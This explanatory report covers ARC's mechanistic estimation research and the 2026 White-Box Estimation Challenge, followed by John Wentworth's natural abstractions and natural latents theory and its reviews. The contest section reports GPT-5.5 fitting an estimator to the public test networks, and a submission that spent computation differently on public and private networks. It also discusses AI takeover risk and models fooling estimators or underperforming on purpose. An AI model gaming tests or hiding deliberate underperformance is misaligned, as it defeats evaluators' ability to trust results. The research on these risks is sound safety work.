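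If the half-spaces were independent, the probability would be 1/2ᵏ. But two half-spaces overlap more when their vectors point slightly the same way. For two unit vectors with a dot product of 0.1, the probability is 1/4 + arcsin(0.1)/(2π), or about 26.6% instead of 25%. With many vectors, the corrections interact, and calculating them all exactly would take too long.

ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time. It starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies it by a function that equals 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside. It then replaces the product with the polynomial of limited degree that fits it best, and repeats this for the next half-space. After the last half-space, it calculates the final polynomial's exact average. The maximum degree is the largest d for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². With 100 dimensions and a budget of 10,000 samples, for example, d is 2.

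ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* places this in a wider family of "deduction–projection" methods, which alternate between an exact step and a simplification that keeps the calculation manageable. The same approach estimates how often a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s. None of these problems needs an explanation π, because their random inputs have no learned structure to explain. In 2025 ARC had no general solution for directions drawn from a lopsided distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

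### Wide networks with random weights

ARC next tried a problem closer to machine learning, estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) when the inputs follow a bell curve. An MLP is a simple neural network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a fixed function. ARC mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its networks had n neurons in every layer and random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training.

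In May 2026 Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, solved this problem for wide networks with a new form of cumulant propagation, which ARC had introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance or covariance, and higher ones describe lopsidedness and relations among three or more variables. The algorithm works as follows:

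1. Start with the inputs, which each have mean 0 and variance 1. All their other cumulants are zero.
2. Calculate how the first layer's weights combine these cumulants.
3. Estimate the cumulants after ReLU has replaced the negative values with zero.
4. Repeat the last two steps for each later layer, and report the mean of the output.

The third step shows why the mean alone isn't enough. Suppose a neuron's value before ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Applying ReLU to the mean gives 0.5, but the true mean after ReLU is about 0.70, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. If the values don't quite follow a bell curve, the third and higher cumulants correct the estimate further.

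These corrections are small in a wide random network, because a sum of many roughly independent terms nearly follows a bell curve, so the algorithm can ignore most of the higher cumulants. Wu and colleagues also found a compact way to track the most important terms just beyond the cut-off. According to the Alignment Research Center, such details turned the 2022 method into one that beats sampling, and its researchers found them only because they were trying to do that.

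The main theorem applies to networks of fixed depth and width n. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The theorem covers accuracies that sampling would need roughly n² or more samples to reach. It holds on average over random weights as the width grows without limit, so it guarantees that the algorithm is faster at some large enough width, but not at any particular width.

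In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of ARC's methods beat random sampling over computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But they often took longer to run, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

The advantage was even larger for rare events. Sampling is almost useless for probabilities well below 1/N, where N is the number of samples. With about the same amount of arithmetic, the new algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. ARC's safety plan requires this kind of result. However, the comparison was only with plain sampling, and in 2024 a more sophisticated form of sampling had outperformed ARC's structural methods at estimating rare outputs.

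The researchers also trained one network to imitate another, using the mechanistic estimate of how much the two networks disagreed instead of measuring the disagreement on samples. This worked, but no better than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center hopes this kind of training will eventually produce models that account for dangerous events too rare to appear in the training data.

The algorithm performs worse as networks get deeper, and matching sampling when depth grows in proportion to width remains an open problem. ARC also expects much more difficulty with random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly and can therefore carry out any computation.

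### Trained networks

Training breaks the assumption behind cumulant propagation because it can make a few high-order relations very important. An algorithm that keeps only low-order cumulants will miss them.

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights used networks with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights was random, and only the second was trained. The researchers approximated the network with a polynomial and wrote its coefficients into the explanation. They could then express each cumulant of the output as an infinite sum of products of these coefficients. They believed they could learn the coefficients during training, but were still looking for an efficient way to compute the sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. ARC called the work substantial progress on a fairly narrow problem.

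AlgZoo, a set of tiny trained networks like those ARC was studying in late 2024, is harder in a different way. One of its networks has only 432 weights and correctly finds the second-largest of ten numbers about 95% of the time. In mid-2026 Christiano said that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

One reader replied with an explanation of the 432-weight network's mistakes and said its accuracy could be calculated exactly from the weights. By this account, the network errs only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close together. The calculated accuracy matched the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. Two independent estimates would rarely agree so closely, so the calculation may have classified the errors in the sample instead of predicting them. The code was private, so other readers could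 not check.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that it knows little about how to describe learned structure. Its best guess is that the explanation should be a kind of compression. For instance, AlphaZero is a large network that learned board games by playing itself, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a string of random bits can produce all its weights. That program takes a very long time to run, so a useful explanation might combine it with longer programs that run faster. ARC had no non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understood, and one of its researchers wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

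### The 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC invited outsiders to improve on its algorithm in a contest run with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants wrote a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average value of each neuron. To score each program, AIcrowd multiplied its error in the last layer by the share of the computing budget it used, subject to a minimum share. Lower scores were better. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

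| Round | Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Budget per network (arithmetic operations) | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Each budget was enough to run the network about 65,000 times. After the launch, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an additional $50,000 in prize money for Phase 1. The best score in Phase 2 earns $50,000, and $20,000 goes to the entry whose ideas most advance ARC's research.

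AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", which went against ARC's expectation. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October, and one contestant wrote that AIcrowd would announce the winners on 15 November.

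In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) collected the published methods and their public Phase 1 scores. According to the census, the final rescoring removed the two leading entries, whose accuracy no published technique could explain. The table compares some of the remaining entries with plain sampling.

| Entry | Method | Score compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
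| ednacob, the leader after the rescoring | Unpublished | About 35 times better |
| Team Puffi, main entry | Fixed set of inputs, with a mechanistic correction | About 7 times better |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed set of inputs | About 4 times better |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Mechanistic | About 2.6 times worse |
| keenanpepper | Learned rules, no sampling | About 3 times worse |

Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles every output, so the methods that use fixed sets of inputs only need to sample the input's direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses directions spread very evenly around a sphere instead of random ones. Several other entrants independently chose nearly the same set of about 66,000 directions. These methods need no random numbers, but they still run the network on some inputs and treat those inputs as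 representative, so they aren't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

Team Puffi's main entry combined the two approaches. It ran the network on a fixed set of inputs, calculated a mechanistic estimate for the ninth layer, and used the difference between that estimate and the run's results to correct the final answer. The correction reduced the error by 17.6%, so most of the entry's advantage came from the choice of inputs. The team's second entry contributed more to ARC's own approach. A full table of fourth-order cumulants for 256 neurons would have more than 4 billion entries, and the team replaced it with at most four patterns. This roughly halved the error of the full fourth-order method with about 1/200 of the computation, but was still worse than plain sampling.

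Depth was the main problem. According to the first edition of *A technique census of Phase 1*, the gain from ARC's third-order method shrank from 46-fold in networks with four layers to 1.3-fold in networks with 32, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. jamesrahenry then tested a simple analytic method at 35 combinations of width and depth. With 64 neurons per layer, it fell behind plain sampling before 24 layers, but with 1,024 neurons it kept up with sampling through at least 48 layers. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were about equal. These results agree with ARC's theory, which predicts an advantage over sampling only when the network is wide enough for its depth, and they suggest that Phase 2 was a fairer test.

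Another contestant, trim_qewas, measured how much methods that track means and covariances could improve. An estimator given the exact means and covariances at every layer would have scored about 12 times better than plain sampling but still about three times worse than the leader, so tracking them more accurately would not be enough to win.

ARC's researchers argue that mechanistic methods should eventually beat clever sampling too. A clever sampler is a program that turns random bits into an estimate, so one can treat it as a new network. If the matching sampling principle is true for every network design, it applies to this network too, and some mechanistic method gives an estimate at least as good as the sampler's. But the contest gave entrants only a few months to find such methods, and no entrant who published their Phase 1 work found one.

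### How much of the contest AI systems wrote

ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to see whether AI systems could make progress on its research when the goal was expressed as a single number. Language models did much of the contestants' work. All 14 write-ups that jamesrahenry added in the final update disclosed help from language models under human direction. One contestant had edited no code by hand, and another listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as an author. A language model also did part of the work on the survey.

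GPT-5.5 also took a shortcut by fitting an estimator to the public test networks, which a second model discovered when it checked the work for an entrant called violeta. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, another contestant pointed to a submission that used varying amounts of computation on the public networks and exactly the same amount on every private one. AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes on new networks that no entrant had seen, so that memorising answers would not help.

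ARC offers a separate prize for ideas because an estimator can win on score even if ARC learns nothing it can use on trained networks. ARC is less interested in finely tuned constants and code nobody can decipher. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) accept ideas from language models but ask entrants to label any explanation they have not checked.

### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in mid-2026, and Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. Christiano planned to spend most of the next six months on the research agenda. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and thought ARC had the most promising single backup plan.

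Christiano thinks the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which is the idea behind the no-coincidence principle. He considers this very likely. Nobody can yet predict how often a language model will solve a certain kind of maths problem without running the model, but he thinks language models differ from other computations only in being more complex. He gives less than even odds to the second assumption, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself, so that an automatic search could do it.

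Overall, he estimated about a 10% chance that ARC would reach its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers obsolete. To reach them, ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, handle models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that sampling cannot. He thought the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant chance ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

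Some readers disputed the case for a backup plan. One argued that current methods don't even align current models, so it made little sense to give them a 70–80% chance of lasting until AI is superhuman. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. But he conceded that existing methods may be good enough in principle while developers apply them too badly to prevent a takeover, in which case work on applying them would help more than a new theory.

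A deeper objection was that alignment is not a property of a network. Whether an assistant has served someone's intentions depends on what that person wanted and on the circumstances, and the weights don't determine either. Even with a complete explanation of the network, someone would still have to decide which behaviour counts as bad. Christiano had no full answer. When another reader asked how translating the intended meaning into mathematics would preserve it, he said ARC would deal first with precisely defined computations and then with things people can observe. The hard part is the next step, referring to hidden facts such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. He called his ideas about this "far from a complete story".

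Another reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would reveal if no human could read it. Christiano answered that it would never include a statement that the program is not trying to win. But if someone used it to estimate the program's chance of winning a particular game, the estimate would fall whenever the program was going to play badly on purpose. Developers could similarly use an explanation of an AI to estimate the chance that investigating some incident would uncover something terrible. He admitted that this fails if an AI can take over so cleverly that an investigation would find nothing.

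One reader suspected that an AI trained to satisfy a mechanistic estimator would learn to fool it. Christiano replied that a mechanistic estimate could reflect what the model would do outside training, unlike a score based on its behaviour in training. That answer assumes the estimator stays accurate when a model is trained to satisfy it, and ARC has so far shown accuracy only on average over random weights. Another reader warned that short explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks would help people build more capable ones.

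### Automating ARC's research

ARC's researchers already use AI assistance extensively. In mid-2026 ARC advertised for an automation lead to build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and automate its work as quickly as possible. The matching sampling principle makes the work easier to automate because it turns much of the agenda into separate problems with measurable answers. A model can propose an algorithm for a new kind of network, and a computer can compare it with sampling. Nobody has a comparable way to score answers about what "mechanistic" means or how to describe learned structure.

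Since September, Christiano has also served on the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which has divided his attention. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. He also saw a meaningful risk that a rapid acceleration would lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

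Christiano was still head of ARC in November, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he saw a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there was no slowdown. He also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. On that forecast, ARC may have little time to use a successful method even if it finds one by mid-2027, the end of the period in which he thought a failure might become clear.

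## What has grant-funded work on natural abstractions produced?

ARC looked for explanations of neural networks that no person would have to understand. John Wentworth bet instead that networks would learn concepts much like ours. LessWrong's page on *Natural Abstraction* gives his hypothesis as he worded it in April 2021. He proposed that only a few facts about a system still matter far away from it, that everyday concepts summarise those facts, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth and David Lorell have since defined such a summary, the natural latent, and produced a theorem about when one mind's concepts translate into another's. They have not yet made the theory work on a large network.

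### Aiming an AI at a human concept

In *The Plan*, Wentworth proposes to use the hypothesis by first learning to find a network's concepts reliably. Researchers would then look for a concept that would make a good goal and write it into whatever part of the network directs its planning. He calls this last step "Retarget the Search" because it assumes that a capable AI solves problems with a general search that people can point at different goals. The step also requires the AI to have a concept that matches what people mean.

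Wentworth does not expect events to follow this plan exactly, so he looks for problems that would delay many different plans. Someone trying to invent a solid-state amplifier in 1940, for example, would have needed quick prototypes and ways to see electric fields, whichever design eventually worked. He thinks abstraction is this kind of problem, because interpretability researchers have to guess which parts of a network represent concepts. They may choose single neurons, or directions in the network's activity, and then find that each one responds to several unrelated things. He thinks this happens because they have picked the wrong units, though many people conclude that networks are hopelessly tangled.

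If the hypothesis is true in a strong form, alignment could be much easier than most people in the field expect. Callum McDougall called this possibility "alignment by default" in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). *AI alignment*, a proposal to the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, argued that in that case large language models would learn faithful models of human values. Their concepts would also be close enough to ours for developers to avoid the hard case of eliciting latent knowledge, in which a network's concepts have no human counterpart.

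Readers of Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* doubted that human values would fit this scheme. One thought that "love" and "humor" depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not find them natural. Another doubted that a mind has any single place where someone could write in a new goal. This reader gave the example of editing a person on a desert island, once, so that they spend much of the next 50 years on one problem in number theory. The person would eventually ask why they were doing it, and an edit that prevented such questions might also ruin their mathematics. A third reader replied that people can easily imagine having different goals and can plan for them nearly as well as for their own. The second reader accepted that this might work for ten minutes but said that an AI's goal would have to last much longer.

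### What lasts in a gas

Wentworth's main example of a natural abstraction is a box of gas. The molecules keep colliding, and each collision multiplies any error in an observer's estimate of their velocities. If every collision made the error ten times larger, for instance, an error in the twentieth decimal place would ruin the prediction after about 20 collisions. Soon the observer can predict the gas's behaviour only from quantities that collisions leave unchanged, which are the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. This limit comes from the gas, so it applies to any observer with the slightest uncertainty about the starting positions, even a superintelligence.

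The Telephone Theorem generalises this example. Wentworth named it after the game in which each player whispers a message to the next. Suppose the message contains two yes-or-no facts, and every player repeats the first correctly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. After 20 players, the first is still right, while the second is right only 50.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Each player hears only the previous one, so the information about the original message can never increase. It must eventually level off, after which each player passes on what remains almost without loss. Information that travels a long way must therefore be carried by something that is approximately conserved, like the energy of the gas.

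The theorem supports the hypothesis by explaining why different minds would have the same few facts left to work with, but it doesn't show that there are always only a few such facts. One reader of the 2025 update gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98 °C. Nobody has an intuitive explanation of why it doesn't freeze at −96 °C, because the answer depends on too many interacting details. The reader suspected that diagrams and explanations are simple because people leave out whatever they can't follow. If so, textbooks make the world look easier to summarise than it is.

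### Natural latents

A latent variable helps explain observations but is not itself observed directly. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses the example of a mixture of sunflowers, which are yellow and usually over 1.5 metres tall, and tulips, which are red and under a metre. Height and colour are strongly related across the whole collection but not within either species, so species explains the relation. A person can also tell the species from either height or colour alone. Species therefore captures all the information that height and colour share, and nothing else.

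In general, let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share when Λ is known. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), the average number of bits someone would still need to identify Λ after seeing one part.

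*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* applies the definition to a biased die rolled 2,000 times, with the first 1,000 rolls as X₁ and the rest as X₂. If the die lands on six 25% of the time, each half should contain 250 sixes, give or take 14. The halves share information because someone who doesn't know the bias and counts 250 sixes in the first half will expect about 250 in the second, instead of the 167 that a fair die would give.

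The bias mediates between the two halves. Someone who knows that the chance of a six is 25% should expect 250 sixes in the second half even if the first half contained 270. The bias is also approximately redundant, since either half alone gives an estimate within three percentage points of the truth about 97% of the time. This holds only for the bias to reasonable precision, because a thousand rolls are too few to determine its fifth decimal place.

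The exact number of sixes in all 2,000 rolls meets neither condition. If the total is 505 and the first half contains 250, the second half must contain exactly 255, so knowing the total makes the halves strongly dependent. Neither half alone determines the total. In *Natural Latents*, their December 2023 LessWrong post, Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using the theory tend to involve this difference between a slightly uncertain quantity and an exact one.

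Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias only twice, the flips are related through the bias, but neither flip is enough to estimate it. An exact natural latent exists only when the two observations both obey some exact constraint and are independent once its value is known. The proven error bounds also get worse as the data is divided into more parts, so splitting 2,000 die rolls into two halves gives a much better guarantee than treating each roll as a separate part.

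When a natural latent exists, it is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts and the largest one recoverable from each part separately. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect different minds to converge on it. A mind with limited room for information should prefer the smallest sufficient summary, while a mind that must cope with missing observations should prefer facts it can recover from several places. They have not proved that learning systems will behave this way.

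### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The 2023 version of the theory used a weaker redundancy condition. X₁ and X₂ each had to give as much information about Λ as the two give together, but neither had to determine Λ. A latent that satisfies this condition is called stochastic because it may contain randomness of its own. One example is the die's bias combined with the result of an unrelated coin flip. The rolls reveal nothing about the flip, so each half of them still gives as much information about the combined variable as both halves together.

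This freedom makes it harder for two people to compare concepts. Alice's latent may include one coin flip and Bob's another, so neither can work out the other's latent exactly, although both contain the same information about the die. In June 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a result for latents that are approximately determined by the observations and so have almost no room for such noise. The stochastic version also uses a step called resampling, which replaces the latent with a new value drawn at random using only the observations. This removes any hidden links between the latent and the rest of the world, but not the mismatch between Alice's and Bob's coin flips.

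A deterministic natural latent satisfies the stronger condition in the definition above, so it cannot include an unrelated coin flip. Two such latents for the same observations must be functions of each other, exactly or approximately. Wentworth and Lorell judged one of their earlier papers mediocre mainly because it used the stochastic version. They want to know whether an approximate deterministic latent exists whenever an approximate stochastic one does. A proof they announced in August 2025 failed, and the question was still open that September.

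### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the clearest version of their main result. Alice and Bob have models of the same environment that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with completely different latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Each latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. The theorem is that Alice can be sure Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

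The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Λᴬ is natural, so Alice can calculate it as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂) and always get the same answer. Because Bob's latent Λᴮ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But they are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λᴮ therefore allows only one value of Λᴬ.

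Conversely, a latent that isn't natural will fail to translate for at least one possible Bob. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ no longer varies once he knows it. Alice's latent then has to be a function of X₁ to translate. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when the latents have small errors. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of ε₁ and Alice's has a redundancy error of ε₂, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero. The second batch leaves 0.058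 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair, so ε₂ is 0.058. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given the bias, to about 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still useful.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this to AI. Suppose Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while a neural network has learned to make the same predictions in some complicated way. If an interpretability researcher finds activity inside the network that mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, that activity must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher can also recover the activity from either hundred alone, it encodes only the bias. Wentworth and Lorell hope eventually to use this method to identify human concepts inside networks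 without assuming that the networks think as people do.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probability of everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about the rest of the world. It also assumes that they divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and that Bob's latent accounts, at least approximately, for the whole relation between the two parts.

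Agreement on predictions is the most restrictive of the three for alignment. A reader pointed out that AI systems can learn from data that people can't make much use of. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the theorem still applies wherever people and the AI agree. But developers most need a translation where the AI knows more than they do. In ARC's example of the vault, a perfect fake picture leaves no trace of the theft in the video, so nobody can recover the diamond's location from the video alone. The location is therefore not a natural latent of the video. It might be a natural latent of different parts of the room, but people and the AI would have to make the same predictions about those parts.

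The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Bob's latent might be an enormous record of everything in X₁, and calculating Alice's latent from it could be very difficult. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding Bob's latent inside a network, either. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth and Lorell add that most everyday concepts, such as cars and trees, are probably more complicated structures built from several natural latents.

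### The yearly plans, 2021–2025

Wentworth has posted a progress report late in every year since 2021. In the first, he proposed clearing up researchers' basic confusions about agency and then building an AI that learns human values. He gave this plan a better than even chance of working in time.

In his 2022 update, posted on 1 December, he reported that theory was advancing considerably faster than he had expected and practical application slightly slower. He noted that this combination can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. He had also tried calculating natural abstractions in a small image network trained on handwritten digits. He was pleased with the result, though at that stage he was only trying to make things in the image move in some natural way.

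At the end of 2023, natural latents solved the biggest problem in Wentworth's mathematics, its inability to handle approximation. He and Lorell decided to apply the theory, and spent three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to build an image editor that would change natural latents inside an existing image-generating network. If the theory was right, users would be able to change things they recognised, such as the position of one person's head, and would notice when the edits went wrong. Their complaints would then show where the theory needed work.

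To save time, Wentworth and Lorell tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. They expected the editor to fail at first but hoped to learn from its failures. It failed, but they learned little from it. They later considered the project a serious mistake. It had performed about as well as the experiment with handwritten digits, but this time they had chosen a much harder task.

A second attempt at a practical use, in fluid mechanics, took several weeks. Engineers who simulate fluids have to decide by hand which large-scale quantities to track. A method that found these quantities automatically could give more accurate simulations for the same amount of computing, and anyone could check whether it did. By the end of 2024 this work had produced nothing notable either. Wentworth and Lorell made more progress on theory that year, including a version of natural latents for an idealised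 learner that considers every computable explanation of its data.

The 2024 update, posted on 31 December, was more pessimistic than earlier ones. Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment researchers would soon agree on a framework and then advance much faster. He now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. Earlier that year, he and Lorell had estimated that they needed to become three or four times as productive to be on track. He didn't think this was absurd, because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. His best guess was that people were overexcited about the new reasoning models, in which case he expected a slump in AI within about a year, but none came.

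The pair were then working on another project with an image generator. Some readers thought they should study language models instead, since words already correspond to concepts that people use. Wentworth replied that he wanted to understand patterns in the physical world, and that pixels relate to that world more directly than words do. Among other things, he wanted to learn how a network gets from pixels to concepts such as dogs and people. Another reader reported that interpretability researchers often get clearer results from larger and more capable language models.

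The 2025 update to *The Plan* contains no results from the new image project. Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold, and possibly the only rigorous one so far, but says that his and Lorell's main focus has moved on. "We need to figure out the next foothold," he writes, adding that they don't yet know what it will look like. He lists several questions that natural latents leave open:

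- Why do so many technical descriptions, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines, and does this format always suffice?
- What is the natural way to represent the information that a natural latent contains?
- How do the laws that connect high-level quantities follow from the small-scale physics? For a gas, the theory might pick out pressure, volume and temperature without supplying the law that relates them.
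- How can someone who knows only the high-level description generate a realistic small-scale state that fits it?

All four questions belong to what Wentworth calls the territory-first approach, which starts from physical systems. In his mind-first approach, researchers would start by training several kinds of neural network on images or video of the real world and looking for structures that appear in all of them. Ideally, they would discover how networks store patterns before knowing what the patterns are, then use the networks to learn about the world.

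Wentworth considers the mind-first approach much less developed. He thinks it will probably need singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how networks learn) or something like it. One reader objected that the standard version of that theory describes a learner that compares every possible setting of its weights. Real training changes the weights in small steps, so it may never reach a solution that works only when a thousand parts are all in place.

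Wentworth responds to the lack of feedback by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. These checks can show that a definition fits gases and dice, but not that a trained network uses natural latents. He expects to keep working on theory until very late, even if powerful AI arrives soon. AI systems could then do some of the research, but people would still have to judge whether the results were real progress.

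### Evidence from networks, and work in 2026

Wentworth received a grant in 2021 to build tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. So far, his and Lorell's own tests on neural networks have produced only one encouraging result, with handwritten digits, and one image editor that failed.

Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence from language learning and neural networks. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the concepts before they hear the words. Researchers find many recognisable concepts inside neural networks and can often combine parts of different networks successfully. University researchers have separately found that different networks represent data in similar ways. These findings make the general hypothesis more plausible, but none of them measures mediation or redundancy. Networks trained on human writing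 and photographs may also share our concepts because people chose the words and pictures.

In the winter of 2025–26, Robert Adragna, a research fellow with the agent foundations group Dovetail, was still asking what it would take to test the hypothesis empirically. He also asked how an abstraction can be universal if it depends on an observer's goals, and he raised the problem of choosing among natural latents. A collection of dogs has the natural latent "dog", but any smaller group within it may share extra features and so have its own latent. Ten dogs form 1,023 groups, and even a small collection of photographs contains far more. The theory would therefore need to predict which latents an AI will learn.

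Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a related theory, may help with such overlapping groups. It has similar aims, according to *Condensation*, an introduction from November 2025, but it uses many latents at once, each for a different set of observations. In March 2026, participants in a research residency showed that any natural latent gives a simple condensation, with at most twice the error. They also showed that a good condensation yields a natural latent for a group of observations when no smaller part of the group shares much information of its own.

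## Who checked the natural abstractions work, and what did they find?

Outside researchers published two detailed reviews of Wentworth's mathematics in 2023. He and Lorell had expected one proof to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents, but in October 2025 two other readers found a fatal flaw in it. All of this checking took place on forums, without a journal or appointed referees.

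### The reviews of 2023

The more thorough review was *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023). The three reviewers met Wentworth to make sure they had understood him, and showed him a draft. They separated the claim that many different minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that abstractions consist of redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. Readers often treated these as one claim.

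Chan and colleagues wrote out full proofs of two results that Wentworth had only sketched. They confirmed the Telephone Theorem and, apart from some technical conditions, his extension of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, an older result in statistics. The extension applies to large systems in which each variable interacts with only a few others. If a short summary of the data contains everything relevant to the system's unknown parameters, most of the system follows an exponential family, a convenient type of distribution that includes the bell curve.

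Wentworth had hoped to show that natural abstractions always lead to such distributions, and his 2022 update mentioned a proof. He told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he now thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false. He had only sketched his arguments about redundant information, and Chan and colleagues could not say whether they would hold up in a full proof.

Their main criticism was that even the sound theorems gave little support to the hypothesis. No theorem showed that different minds converge on the same abstractions, or that abstractions come as separate concepts instead of blending into each other. Wentworth had also said it was "basically proven" that a small summary captures what matters far away, but his theorems did not address the summary's size.

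Chan and colleagues also found several gaps in the theory:

- **Distance.** The theorems described what survives over an infinite distance. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of what lasts forever would miss it.
- **Representation.** The theorems measured information without asking how hard it is to use. A scrambled message may contain all the information in the original and still be impossible to decode in practice.
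- **Choice of variables.** Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. The position of either one reveals the side, so that information is redundant. A physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles, and then only the centre reveals the side.

Wentworth replied point by point in a comment, *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* (2023). He agreed with the criticisms about distance and representation, said he was already working on both, and admitted he had been overexcited when he wrote "basically proven". He disputed the criticism about variables, arguing that there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world because physical influences are local. The reviewers answered that describing many particles by their common centre also seems perfectly reasonable, even though it combines distant parts.

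Wentworth and the reviewers then argued about how rigorous early theory should be. Wentworth preferred to add formality only when he knew the right kind, and thought academia rewards making work easy to defend over finding the truth quickly. The reviewers had some sympathy with this, and one admitted to having put things in papers purely to make them easier to defend. But they thought more precision would have helped Wentworth reach true results sooner. He later conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected when he wrote most of the posts they reviewed.

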